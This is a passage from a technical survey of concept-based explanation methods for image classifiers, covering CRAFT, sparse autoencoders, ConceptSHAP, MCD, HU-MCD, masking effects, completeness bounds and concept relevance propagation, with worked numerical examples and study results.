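Fel and colleagues returned to patches with CRAFT, but replaced ACE's padded segments with rectangular crops. Modern training routines often crop and resize images, so these crops resemble the images a network was trained on. CRAFT averages each crop's feature maps over their positions and applies NMF to the resulting vectors. For a new image, it keeps the dictionary fixed and solves only for the coefficients.

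CRAFT collects the images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their true label. The set for "shovel" can therefore include the misclassified astronaut image from the first section. Leaving out misclassified images would hide the concepts that led to the errors.

Some concepts still make no sense to a person. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the later layers of the classifier, where the activations of images from one class become more and more alike because the last layer only has to tell the classes apart. Patterns that were distinct in earlier layers may have merged by then.

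CRAFT breaks down a puzzling concept recursively. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that concept, goes back to an earlier layer and factorizes the activations of just those crops. The resulting directions represent sub-concepts. A user can repeat this with any sub-concept that is still unclear, which also makes the choice of a single layer less critical than in ACE.

Fel and colleagues tested recursion with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. In one task, participants looked for the intruder among five crops. Experts found it 70.2% of the time for the original concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. Laypeople improved from 61.1% to 67.0%, which was just significant. In the other task, participants chose whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or its parent. Both experts and laypeople chose the sub-concept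 about three times in four. Recursion seems to make concepts slightly more coherent. The intruder scores are well below the 99% that ACE reached in a similar test, though the images and participants were different.

### Relevance as a share of variance

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score, which is computed from gradients. Gradients in large networks are noisy, and more so the further a layer is from the output. CRAFT instead varies the amount of each concept and measures how much the class score changes.

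It multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number m between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and passes it through the rest of the network. A value of 0 removes the concept and 1 leaves it as it was. After many repetitions, the class score y has a certain variance, and the total Sobol index of concept i is the share of it that involves that concept:

Sᵢ = E[ Var(y | all the random numbers except mᵢ) ] / Var(y)

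The numerator is the variance caused by changing concept i alone while all the other concepts are held at a random setting, averaged over many such settings.

For the van photo, y = 3.75 m₁ + 0.5 m₂ + 0.25, where m₁ belongs to the wheel and m₂ to the road. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so the wheel contributes a variance of 3.75²/12 ≈ 1.17 and the road 0.5²/12 ≈ 0.02. Their Sobol indices are 98% and 2%.

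ICE's contributions for the same photo, 3.75 and 0.5, are in a ratio of 88 to 12. The Sobol index widens this gap because it squares the effects, and it also loses their sign. If the road lowered the van score by 0.5 instead of raising it, its index would still be 2%, so the index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the class score.

The index is useful because it captures interactions between concepts. Suppose a network responded only to wheels and lettering together, so that y = m₁m₂. Each concept would then get an index of 4/7, or 57%. The two indices add up to more than 100% because the variance the concepts cause jointly counts toward both. In tests that removed concepts in order of importance, the Sobol ranking identified influential concepts better than the TCAV ranking did.

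### Concept heatmaps and the test of usefulness

CRAFT also produces a heatmap for each concept, showing which pixels affect that concept's coefficient. For the astronaut, one map marks the "dirt" and another the "ski pants".

Many heatmap methods need a gradient, which is hard to get here because the coefficient is found by a search instead of computed from a formula. Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation. The coefficients satisfy certain equations at the best solution, and these equations determine how the coefficients change when the activation changes slightly. Combining this with the network's own gradients gives the gradient of the coefficient with respect to the pixels.

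They then tested whether explanations help people predict a network's behaviour. Participants studied some images with the network's answers and an explanation, then guessed its answers for new images. The utility score divides their accuracy by that of people who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. The first task used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, the second used leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and the third used a network that confused kit foxes with red foxes.

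| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six heatmap methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with concept heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's explanations predicted the network's answer correctly 94% of the time on average, compared with 62% for people who saw none. For leaves, CRAFT did only slightly better than the best heatmaps. For foxes, no explanation helped, and people who saw CRAFT's concepts did worse than those who saw no explanation, at 52% against 60%. CRAFT seems to work well when a network follows a simple rule that people can see in a few crops. The foxes were meant to represent complicated failures, where an explanation would be most useful.

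### Prevalence, reliability and the orange

CRAFT's Sobol indices are global scores. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues computed local scores for every image and summarised them with two numbers per concept. Prevalence is how often the concept is the most important one for an image, and reliability is the network's accuracy on those images.

In the "lemon" class, the texture of the peel was the leading concept in 90% of the images. Another concept was a pile of round yellow objects, and when this was the leading concept, the network was right only 40% of the time.

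They then looked at images the network had misclassified as lemons. One showed an orange, and its leading concept was the peel, which has much the same texture on both fruits. Another showed a cathedral roof, which was wedge-shaped like a slice of lemon. The local scores connect the peel to a particular error, so photos of oranges would probably be a good test of the network. Replacing the peel in the photo would test the explanation more directly.

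Reliability can mislead readers who treat it as evidence of cause and effect. Photos of piled fruit may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as small or partly hidden lemons, so the network might do no better on them if it did not use the pile.

### Sparse autoencoders and the changing dictionary

ICE and CRAFT typically extract at most a few dozen concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders, the last entry in the table of methods, can learn thousands of concepts for a whole network. An encoder, usually a single layer of artificial neurons, computes the coefficients, and the dictionary turns them back into an activation. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary on millions of activations, while a restriction keeps most coefficients at zero.

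This scales well, but Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *Archetypal SAE* that the concepts depend heavily on chance. They trained the same autoencoder several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values. To compare two runs, they matched the concepts as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. The table shows results for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, with 2,000 concepts. The two NMF variants accept the negative activations that such a network produces.

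| Method | Variance of the activations explained | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, a common sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in the next, so a user would have explained the network differently depending on the run. The severity of this problem varies. *FaCT* (2025) compared autoencoders that differed in how many concepts could be active at once, and reports similarities of 0.76 and 0.70 for two layers of a CNN.

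Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed the archetypal autoencoder in the last row as a remedy. Each concept must be a weighted average of real activations (in practice, of 32,000 k-means centres), apart from a small permitted deviation. Based on the table, this appears to give the stability of NMF without its poor reconstruction.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the explanation. All the archetypal runs began with the same k-means centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training. They repeated the experiment on DINOv2 activations from photos of rabbits and measured the average distance between paired concepts, where 0 means identical dictionaries. Ordinary autoencoders with random starts ended up 0.43 apart, and archetypal ones 0.24. But ordinary autoencoders that began with the same k-means centres ended up only 0.07 apart.

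They also gave the archetypal autoencoder random starts in a language model, and its runs moved towards each other more slowly than those of an ordinary autoencoder. The experiments cover one image class and one set of training options, so the restriction might still help elsewhere, but the original comparison isn't evidence that it does. A shared start makes an explanation repeatable, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the concepts belong to the network, because runs that start and stay together would agree even on arbitrary concepts.

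In the most recent attempt, *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) return to an older technique. They drop the encoder and solve for each activation's coefficients separately, much as CRAFT does for a new image. They tested this on two vision and two language models with three random seeds each. The average similarity between dictionaries was 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six kinds of autoencoder but only 1.9% above the best of them. The coefficients improved more, by 13.3% over the best competing method, but training is slower.

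In artificial data with known concepts, Choi and colleagues found that methods whose runs agreed also tended to recover the true concepts, with a correlation of 0.90. Agreement between independent runs is therefore worth checking, especially with real networks, where there is often little other evidence that the concepts are correct. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that classical dictionary learning often reaches the same solution each time. This favours NMF with a small dictionary over a large autoencoder for a user who wants to explain a single class.

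### Giving the concepts names

NMF also favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and these may hardly affect the class score. Bhusal and colleagues therefore designed FACE to also keep the class probabilities from the rebuilt activations close to those from the originals. This can change the explanation. For a network that recognised rabbits, CRAFT's top concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body.

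The other weakness is that a person still has to name the concepts afterwards. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order with Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD). A language model proposes 25 short descriptions for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. Then CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, rates how well each description fits each part of a photo. LAD draws a small red circle around a part to direct CLIP to it.

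These ratings become the coefficients U. LAD holds them fixed and learns only the directions V that best rebuild the classifier's activations, so each direction has a name from the start. For a new photo, LAD keeps the directions fixed and solves for the coefficients as CRAFT does. These coefficients therefore depend on the classifier's activations rather than CLIP.

Akash and colleagues compared the methods on a CNN and 500 ImageNet classes. The insertion score measures how quickly the classifier's accuracy returns as concepts are added back to an empty activation, starting with the most important, and the deletion score measures how quickly accuracy falls as concepts are removed. Higher is better for both scores.

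| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| LAD with learned coefficients | 0.942 | 0.507 |

In the last row, LAD learns the coefficients instead of taking them from CLIP, which makes it ordinary NMF, and its deletion score drops from 0.902 to 0.507. The descriptions evidently change which directions LAD finds, rather than just labelling the ones NMF would have found. FACE still does better on deletion, probably because it can use any direction that affects the output, whether or not there is a word for it.

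Neither score measures whether a name is right. A direction called "maple neck" can be very important for "electric guitar" and still respond to something that usually appears with the neck, such as the player's hand. The vocabulary also limits what LAD can find. A language model asked to describe apple scab would be unlikely to mention a light purple background, the kind of shortcut that ACE found in the plant-disease classifier. Unnamed concepts are harder to interpret, but they can capture features that nobody thought to include in a vocabulary.

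## Concepts as subspaces whose scores add up: ConceptSHAP, MCD and HU-MCD

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) objected in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that neither TCAV nor ACE measures how much of a network's behaviour a set of concepts covers. A TCAV score concerns one concept on its own, so ten concepts can all have high scores and still leave out most of what the network uses to tell its classes apart.

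Model completeness is how well someone could recover the model's outputs from the concepts alone, while attribution completeness is whether the relevance scores for an image add up to its class score. ConceptSHAP, the method of Yeh and colleagues, is designed for model completeness. Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD) and its successor HU-MCD are designed mainly for attribution completeness.

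### Completeness as recovered accuracy

Yeh and colleagues throw away the activation and keep only a few numbers per position in the image, one for each concept. Each number is the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction, set to zero if it falls below a threshold. A small extra network, r, turns these numbers back into an activation, and the classifier's own upper half g computes the class scores from it. The completeness of a set of concepts S is

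η(S) = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a classifier separates police vans from ambulances with 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. If r and g together reach 86% from two concepts, "lettering" and "blue paint", the concepts' completeness is (86 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.9. Only r needs training. Keeping g ties the result to the classifier under study, since an entirely new network might use the concepts in ways this classifier doesn't.

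The accuracy is measured against the true labels, so the score rises when correct answers are recovered and gives little information about the network's mistakes. Kůr and colleagues later compared the recovered outputs with the model's own outputs instead.

An extreme case shows why concepts have to be judged together. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of features are present, and each feature is present half the time, independently of the others. Knowing all but one of the features doesn't help predict the answer, so the completeness of that set is 0. Adding the last feature raises it to 1. TCAV might miss all of these concepts, because the effect of adding one feature changes sign depending on the others.

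### Dividing the total fairly

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness score among the concepts with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. It imagines adding the concepts one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each concept its average gain:

sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S with i) − η(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of concepts that don't include concept i, and m is the number of concepts. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the concepts in which exactly those in S come before i.

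In the van example, let lettering alone have a completeness of 0.5 and blue paint alone 0.3.

| Order | Gain from lettering | Gain from blue paint |
|---|---|---|
| Lettering first | 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Blue paint first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The two scores add up to 0.9, the completeness of the pair. Shapley values are the only scores that always add up this way and also meet three other conditions: interchangeable concepts get equal scores, a concept that never adds to completeness gets zero, and if several completeness measures are combined in a weighted sum, each concept's scores combine with the same weights.

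A concept's Shapley value still depends on which other concepts are in the set. If "blue paint" were a copy of "lettering", each would get half the score that lettering would get alone, and a user might overlook both. In an experiment with 50 kinds of animal, Yeh and colleagues therefore deleted near-duplicates, which cut 70 concepts to 53. Since 53 concepts have about 9 quadrillion subsets, the Shapley values have to be estimated from a sample of them.

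A concept's ConceptSHAP score also differs from its influence on the output. Yeh and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of film reviews, which gave its test reviews an average score of 0.516 for being positive. Appending phrases from a bluntly negative concept lowered the average to 0.103, while phrases from a milder negative concept lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. They suggest that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews, which the blunt one does not cover.

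ConceptSHAP can also find the concepts. It adjusts the directions and r together to improve the recovered predictions, while extra terms pull each direction towards its most similar patches and push the directions apart. Yeh and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of up to 15 shapes, with labels that depended on only five of them. Graduate students looked at each method's grounding elements and named the shape that the elements shared. They identified all five relevant shapes with ConceptSHAP, 3.9 on average with PCA, 3.75 with k-means and 3.0 with ACE, which tended to return the same shape more than once. Only eight people tested each method, and the researchers had asked for exactly five concepts, although the correct number would be unknown for a real network.

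The method's main inconvenience is the extra network, which can take a long time to train, according to *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024). The completeness score also depends partly on how well that network is trained.

### MCD: a concept with several directions

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) doesn't use the extra network. It also represents a concept as a subspace, which contains every combination of several directions, instead of as a single direction. A wheel seen from the side and a wheel seen at an angle may activate different combinations of channels, and one direction can't represent both.

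Like ICE, MCD passes whole photos through the network and treats the activation at each position of the grid as a separate vector. It then looks for groups of vectors that share a subspace. It does this with sparse subspace clustering, which relies on the idea that a vector can usually be built from a few others in its own subspace, even if they are far away.

Take the three channels from the NMF example again, for dark rims, fine grain and flat grey surfaces. Three wheel patches have activations (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and two road patches have (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 4). The second wheel patch, which shows mostly tread, is exactly as far from the nearest road patch as from the nearest wheel patch, so distance gives no reason to put it with the wheels. But it is a combination of the other two wheel patches:

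(0, 2, 0) = 2 × (2, 1, 0) − 2 × (2, 0, 0)

The road patches don't help build it, because they add grey that only another road patch could cancel. The second road patch is twice the first.

The algorithm searches for such combinations for every vector, with a penalty that keeps most coefficients at or near zero. It links vectors that appear in each other's combinations, and spectral clustering then divides the vectors into groups with many links inside and few between them. MCD discards vectors with unusually large coefficients, using a cut-off at the 75th percentile, so a stray patch doesn't have to join a group as it would in k-means. Finally, it applies PCA to each group and keeps the main directions as the concept's basis. In the example, "wheel" gets two directions and "road" gets one.

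### The residual makes the sum exact

The concept subspaces rarely fill the whole activation space, so MCD adds one more subspace, the residual, which contains everything perpendicular to all of them (the paper calls it the orthogonal complement). If the concept subspaces don't overlap, every activation can be split in exactly one way into a part from each concept and a part from the residual.

We can see this by adding a fourth channel that neither wheels nor road use. A position in a photo has the activation (3, 3, 2, 1), and the weights for "police van" are w = (2, 1, 0, −2). Each part's contribution is its dot product with w.

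| Part | Activation | Length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (3, 2, 0, 0) | 3.6 | 8 |
| Road | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2.2 | 1 |
| Residual | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | −2 |
| Whole activation | (3, 3, 2, 1) | | 7 |

The contributions add up to 7, the same value the network computes from the whole activation, apart from the bias. ICE's contribution is the special case where a concept has one direction, but ICE has no residual for what its concepts don't capture.

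MCD shows activation and relevance in separate pictures. A concept activation map plots the length of a concept's part at each position and shows where the concept is. A concept relevance heatmap plots the contributions, which can be negative, and shows where the concept raises or lowers the class score. The photos with the strongest activation serve as grounding elements. Vielhaben and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between the activation maps and the positive parts of the relevance heatmaps, so a reader with only the activation map would often misjudge the relevance.

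For one photo of a police van, MCD found five concepts, which the researchers describe as windows with livery, livery, blue lights, building and tyres. The first two contributed most of the class score. The residual, mainly background, was the only part that lowered it.

MCD measures completeness from the class weights, without any training or test images. It splits w into the same parts as an activation and calculates

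completeness = 1 − |w(residual)|² / |w|²

In the example this is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. Each concept's global relevance score is the length of its part of w. Unlike the local scores, these global scores do not simply add up. If the subspaces are perpendicular, the squared lengths add up to the completeness. Otherwise, the completeness also depends on the angles between the subspaces. In the example, w = (2, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, −2) has no road part, so the global score for road is 0 even though road added 1 to this photo's score.

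### Fewer concepts, but larger ones

Vielhaben and colleagues counted how many concepts each method needs to reach a completeness of 0.5 and averaged the counts over ten ImageNet classes. They used a ResNet50 with 2,048 channels in its last hidden layer.

| Method | Concepts needed | Directions per concept |
|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 |

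They conclude that MCD is about 30 times as concise as ICE, but they compare it with the PCA version of ICE, not the NMF version that Zhang and colleagues found much easier for people to read. MCD also uses more directions in total, roughly 210 against 147. It puts them into fewer groups, which is an advantage only if each group of 44 directions has one meaning.

The number of concepts needed also depends on how the network was trained. Five concepts for "beach wagon" gave a completeness of 0.89 in an older ResNet50 but 0.49 in a ResNet50 trained with a newer procedure. Across the ten classes, completeness was lower with 30 concepts in the newer network than with three in the older one. A fixed number of concepts, such as ACE's 25 clusters, can therefore explain one network almost fully and another poorly.

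### How filling and stretching distort predictions

MCD's maps follow the coarse grid of the last layer, so they look blocky and often cut across objects. Segments that follow object outlines would be easier to read, but using them raises the same problem as in ACE of how to fill the area around each segment.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how serious this problem is. They blacked out small squares in ImageNet photos and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. With half of each photo blacked out, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes that the pattern of black squares resembles, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the photo was missing, the network's wrong predictions had little to do with what remained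 visible.

These artefacts also affect explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, which scores image regions by masking them, with eight different fill colours. The resulting explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones did. Blacking out the regions LIME had ranked highest changed the ResNet-50's predictions about as often as blacking out random regions. A deletion test with a poor fill may therefore not distinguish a good explanation from a worthless one.

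Inpainting fills the gap with plausible image content, which looks more natural but can restore the feature that was removed. If someone removes a dog's snout, the generative model may well paint another one. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) mentions this case and proposes a way to avoid filling the image.

Layer masking sends a mask through the network alongside the image. Before each convolution, it discards all values outside the mask and fills a narrow border around the visible region with the average of the neighbouring visible values. It repeats the filling outwards until the border is as wide as the filter, which prevents the filter from responding to an artificial edge. Any output that depends on at least one visible value stays in the mask for the next layer. At the end, the network averages its feature maps over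 the visible positions only, so a small segment doesn't get a weak activation just because it is small.

Balasubramanian and Feizi removed more and more of each photo in random order and averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over the whole process.

| What replaces the removed region | Square patches | SLIC segments |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Grey | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Nothing (layer masking) | 0.58 | 0.54 |

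With half of the squares removed, accuracy was still above 70% with layer masking. Filling the squares with grey, as ACE does, was only slightly better than filling them with black. Layer masking also reduces another leak, which is that the shape of a hole can reveal what was removed. When the researchers removed the sunglasses from photos of sunglasses, the black or grey hole still helped the network give the right answer.

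### HU-MCD: readable segments inside the same arithmetic

Grobrügge and colleagues combined layer masking with MCD in HU-MCD (Human-Understandable MCD). They cut 400 photos per class into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network trained on human-annotated masks. They kept the finest division of each photo but dropped segments covering less than 1% of it. The classifier processes each segment at its original size and place, with the rest of the photo masked. Sparse subspace clustering then groups the segments' activations, and the remaining steps follow MCD. The number of clusters for each class is its average number of segments per photo, which ranges from 11 for airliners to 20 for police vans.

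For HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues had to loosen the masking, because SAM's outlines are so tight that the blurred border can erase a shape. A well-cut tyre, for example, would turn into a uniform dark area. They apply the first convolution to the whole photo and mask only its output, which keeps the outline but lets in a thin band of the surroundings. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the photo, they shrink the segment first, because a background would otherwise reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

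Grobrügge and colleagues also compared this masking with two kinds of grey filling, one that left the segment in place and one that cropped and enlarged it as ACE does. With either alternative, the relevance scores did worse in tests that removed or added concepts in order of relevance. The two alternatives did about equally well, which surprised them, since a small segment left in place is surrounded by far more grey. They infer that distorting a segment's size and proportions also worsens the scores. This is plausible and agrees with what Posada-Moreno and colleagues found with SPACE, but enlarging a segment also removes grey, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

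In the human study, 41 participants did the matching task that Zhang and colleagues used to test ICE, again with five concepts to choose from. They also marked which concepts they could recognise and described each in a word or two.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Recognisable concepts | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
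| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Of the three methods, MCD produced the concepts that were hardest to understand, even though its scores add up exactly. Participants thought they recognised half of its concepts but could hardly tell them apart, and they used similar words for different ones. The absolute figures may be somewhat high because the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20% and let participants choose up to three answers, but the gap between HU-MCD and the other methods is too large for this to explain.

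HU-MCD also identified human hands as a concept for "tailed frog", because people often hold the frogs in the photos. A clean cut-out of a hand makes this shortcut easy to recognise.

In the deletion test, Grobrügge and colleagues removed concepts, most relevant first, from 500 photos, 50 from each of ten classes. Accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD's ranking than with MCD's or ACE's. In the reverse test, which starts from a fully masked photo, HU-MCD was at least as good as MCD throughout, and ACE did little better than a random order. The tests used only concepts that appeared in at least 75% of the images, so they did not cover rarer ones.

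HU-MCD splits the activation of one masked segment at a time, so its concept contributions add up exactly to the score the network would give that segment alone. The combined scores of all the segments are not guaranteed to match the score of the whole photo, because the network processes each segment separately.

### How far an incomplete set can be off

Most methods have no residual, and even users of MCD may want to leave it out. Kůr and colleagues worked out how much can go wrong in that case. They treat every method as an encoder, which turns an activation into concept coefficients, and a decoder, which turns the coefficients back into an activation. This gives three errors, each a root mean square over many images:

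- the reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the decoded ones;
- the fidelity error is the difference between the model's outputs and the outputs that g computes from the decoded activations;
- the completeness error is the smallest difference from the model's outputs that any function of the coefficients could achieve.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

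where L is the Lipschitz constant of g, the largest factor by which g can magnify a difference between two activations. The first inequality holds because decoding and then applying g is one of the functions allowed in the completeness error, so the best function can't be worse. The second follows from the definition of L. For a single class score computed from the last hidden layer, L is simply the length of the weight vector.

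In the van example, L = √(2² + 1² + 0² + 2²) = 3. Suppose the user drops the residual, and a second photo has the activation (9, 3, 2, 3).

| | Class score | Score without the residual | Output error | Activation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Photo 2 | 15 | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Root mean square | | | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The upper bound on the fidelity error is 3 × 2.2, or about 6.7, and the actual error is 4.5. The completeness error can still be zero. In both photos the fourth channel is a third of the first. If this is true of all photos, a new head can produce exactly the right scores by giving the first channel a weight of 2 − 2/3 = 4/3 and ignoring the fourth.

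ConceptSHAP's extra network r could learn the same trick. A set of concepts can have perfect model completeness because it predicts the classifier's output, even though the classifier relies on something outside the set. The difference would appear only in photos where the usual correlation does not hold, and such photos are often why someone wants an explanation.

Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 with 5, 25 and 50 concepts from each of five methods. The bounds held but were loose. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound before the final layer and about a tenth after the last convolutional block. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect the class scores, and after the convolutional block, errors at different positions also partly cancelled out. Fitting new heads reduced the error by at most 9%, so the trick with the correlated channel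 seems to have helped little here, although a better head might exist.

The fidelity error was large, at around 6 for the predicted class in the methods with linear decoders. If the other class scores stay the same, a change of 6 in one logit changes the odds of that class by a factor of about 400. Fifty concepts are evidently too few to reproduce the scores of a network with 1,000 classes, though a dictionary fitted to one class should do better on that class.

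### When three ways of scoring agree

Besides the concepts, a user has to choose an attribution rule. Kůr and colleagues compare three:

- insertion adds one concept to an empty representation and records the change in the class score;
- occlusion removes one concept from the full representation and records the drop;
- gradient-times-input multiplies the concept's coefficient by the slope of the class score.

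Suppose the decoder and g together are affine, so they compute a weighted sum plus a constant: score = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂. Adding concept 1 when no other concept is present raises the score by a₁v₁. Removing it from the full sum lowers the score by the same amount, because the other terms cancel. Multiplying the slope a₁ by v₁ also gives a₁v₁. All three rules agree, and the contributions plus b add up exactly to the reconstructed score. The difference between this total and the model's real score is the fidelity error.

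The agreement no longer holds when the network has nonlinear layers above the cut or when the decoder is nonlinear. For example, if the score is (v₁ + v₂)² and both coefficients equal 1, the score is 4.

| Rule | Contribution of each concept | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 4 − 1 = 3 | 6 |
| Gradient-times-input | 4 × 1 = 4 | 8 |

None of the sums is correct. Each concept strengthens the other's effect, and insertion leaves out this joint effect while the other two rules count it more than once. With two concepts, the Shapley value is the average of insertion and occlusion, which here gives 2 for each concept and a sum of 4. Shapley values always add up to the total, whether or not the function is curved, but the number of combinations to evaluate doubles with every additional concept.

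Kůr and colleagues also bound the error of the sum for curved functions:

additivity error ≤ M × √(mean of |v|⁴)

M measures how fast the slope can change, and |v| is the length of the vector of coefficients. In the example M is 4 and |v|² is 2, so the bound is 8, while the actual errors are 2, 2 and 4. On the ResNet-50 with a nonlinear decoder, the bound was between about 1,700 and 2,700 and the actual errors never exceeded 4.5, so the bound holds but is far too loose to show that a real explanation is accurate.

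Gradient-times-input came closest to adding up in that experiment, with errors of at most 0.25. For insertion and occlusion, the error grew as the number of concepts rose from 5 to 50, even though the reconstruction improved. A user who wants scores that add up should therefore cut the network just before its final linear layer, where MCD and ICE already work, and use a linear decoder. However, this excludes the colours and simple textures found in earlier layers.

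### What the residual costs the reader

MCD has no reconstruction error, because the concepts and the residual together give back the whole activation. Its contributions therefore add up exactly, but they would do so for any choice of subspaces, even a few random directions with everything else put in the residual. Evidence that the concepts mean anything has to come from the grounding elements and from tests on the model, not from the exact sum.

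The larger the residual, the more the explanation leaves out. In their main comparisons, Vielhaben and colleagues chose the number of concepts so that completeness was 0.5, which leaves half of the squared class weights unassigned to any concept. HU-MCD's completeness ranged from 0.65 for airliners to 0.79 for police vans, leaving 21% to 35% unassigned. Completeness is a property of the class weights, so the residual can affect the scores of two photos differently even when completeness is the same. In the van example, completeness is 0.56, and the residual lowers the first photo's score by 2 and the second's by 6.

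The residual also includes the effects of rare features. HU-MCD counts a cluster as a concept only if it has more than 50 segments, so it would probably miss the photographer's logo that ACE's frequency rules discard. But the logo's effect on the score would go to the residual, or partly to concepts with similar activations, so HU-MCD at least measures how much of the score its concepts leave unexplained. If the residual is larger than the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, the concepts can't explain why the network chose one class over the other, however clear their pictures are.

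## Scoring relevance first and grouping afterwards: concept relevance propagation

ACE, ICE, CRAFT and HU-MCD all look for patterns in the activations first and then measure how much each pattern counts towards a class. The drawback is that when a network responds in much the same way to two things but uses them differently, these methods will group the two together before measuring their separate effects. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), by Achtibat and colleagues, reverses the order. It calculates the relevance of every channel in a layer for one class and one photo, and the user then looks for meaning and groupings among the channels that scored highly.

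### Passing the score backwards

CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older way of producing heatmaps. LRP starts with the class score and passes it down through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among its inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

R(i ← j) = (aᵢ wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between input i and unit j, zⱼ is the sum of aᵢwᵢⱼ over all inputs, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. An input's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the units above it. Apart from the effect of biases, the total relevance is the same at every layer.

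Suppose a tiny network sees an image with two regions, the left with activation 2 and the right with activation 1. It has two channels:

wheel: 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3

lettering: 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 4

If the wheel channel has a value of 3, the lettering channel has a value of 4, and the score for "police van" is 1 × wheel + 2 × lettering, the score is 3 + 8 = 11. The wheel channel therefore has a relevance of 3 and the lettering channel a relevance of 8. The rule then divides each channel's relevance between the regions.

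| Relevance for "police van" | Left region | Right region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the wheel channel | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Through the lettering channel | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Ordinary LRP heatmap | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The ordinary heatmap shows the two regions as about equally important, but not that they matter for different reasons. CRP keeps the rows apart. To compute the first row, it sets the relevance of all the other channels in the layer to zero and propagates the remaining relevance downwards. Achtibat and colleagues call this conditioning on a channel, and it takes one backward pass through the network. The row's total is the channel's relevance score.

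The score also depends on the class. Suppose the network computes "bicycle" as 2 × wheel − 1 × lettering, which gives 6 − 4 = 2. The photo and activations are the same as before, but lettering now has a relevance of −4.

At the top of the network, this relevance is activation times class weight, like ICE's contribution when the concept is a single channel. Further down, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient-times-input in any network whose only nonlinear step is setting negative values to zero. Practical versions change the division slightly, for example by adding a small constant to zⱼ so that the shares don't become huge when zⱼ is close to zero.

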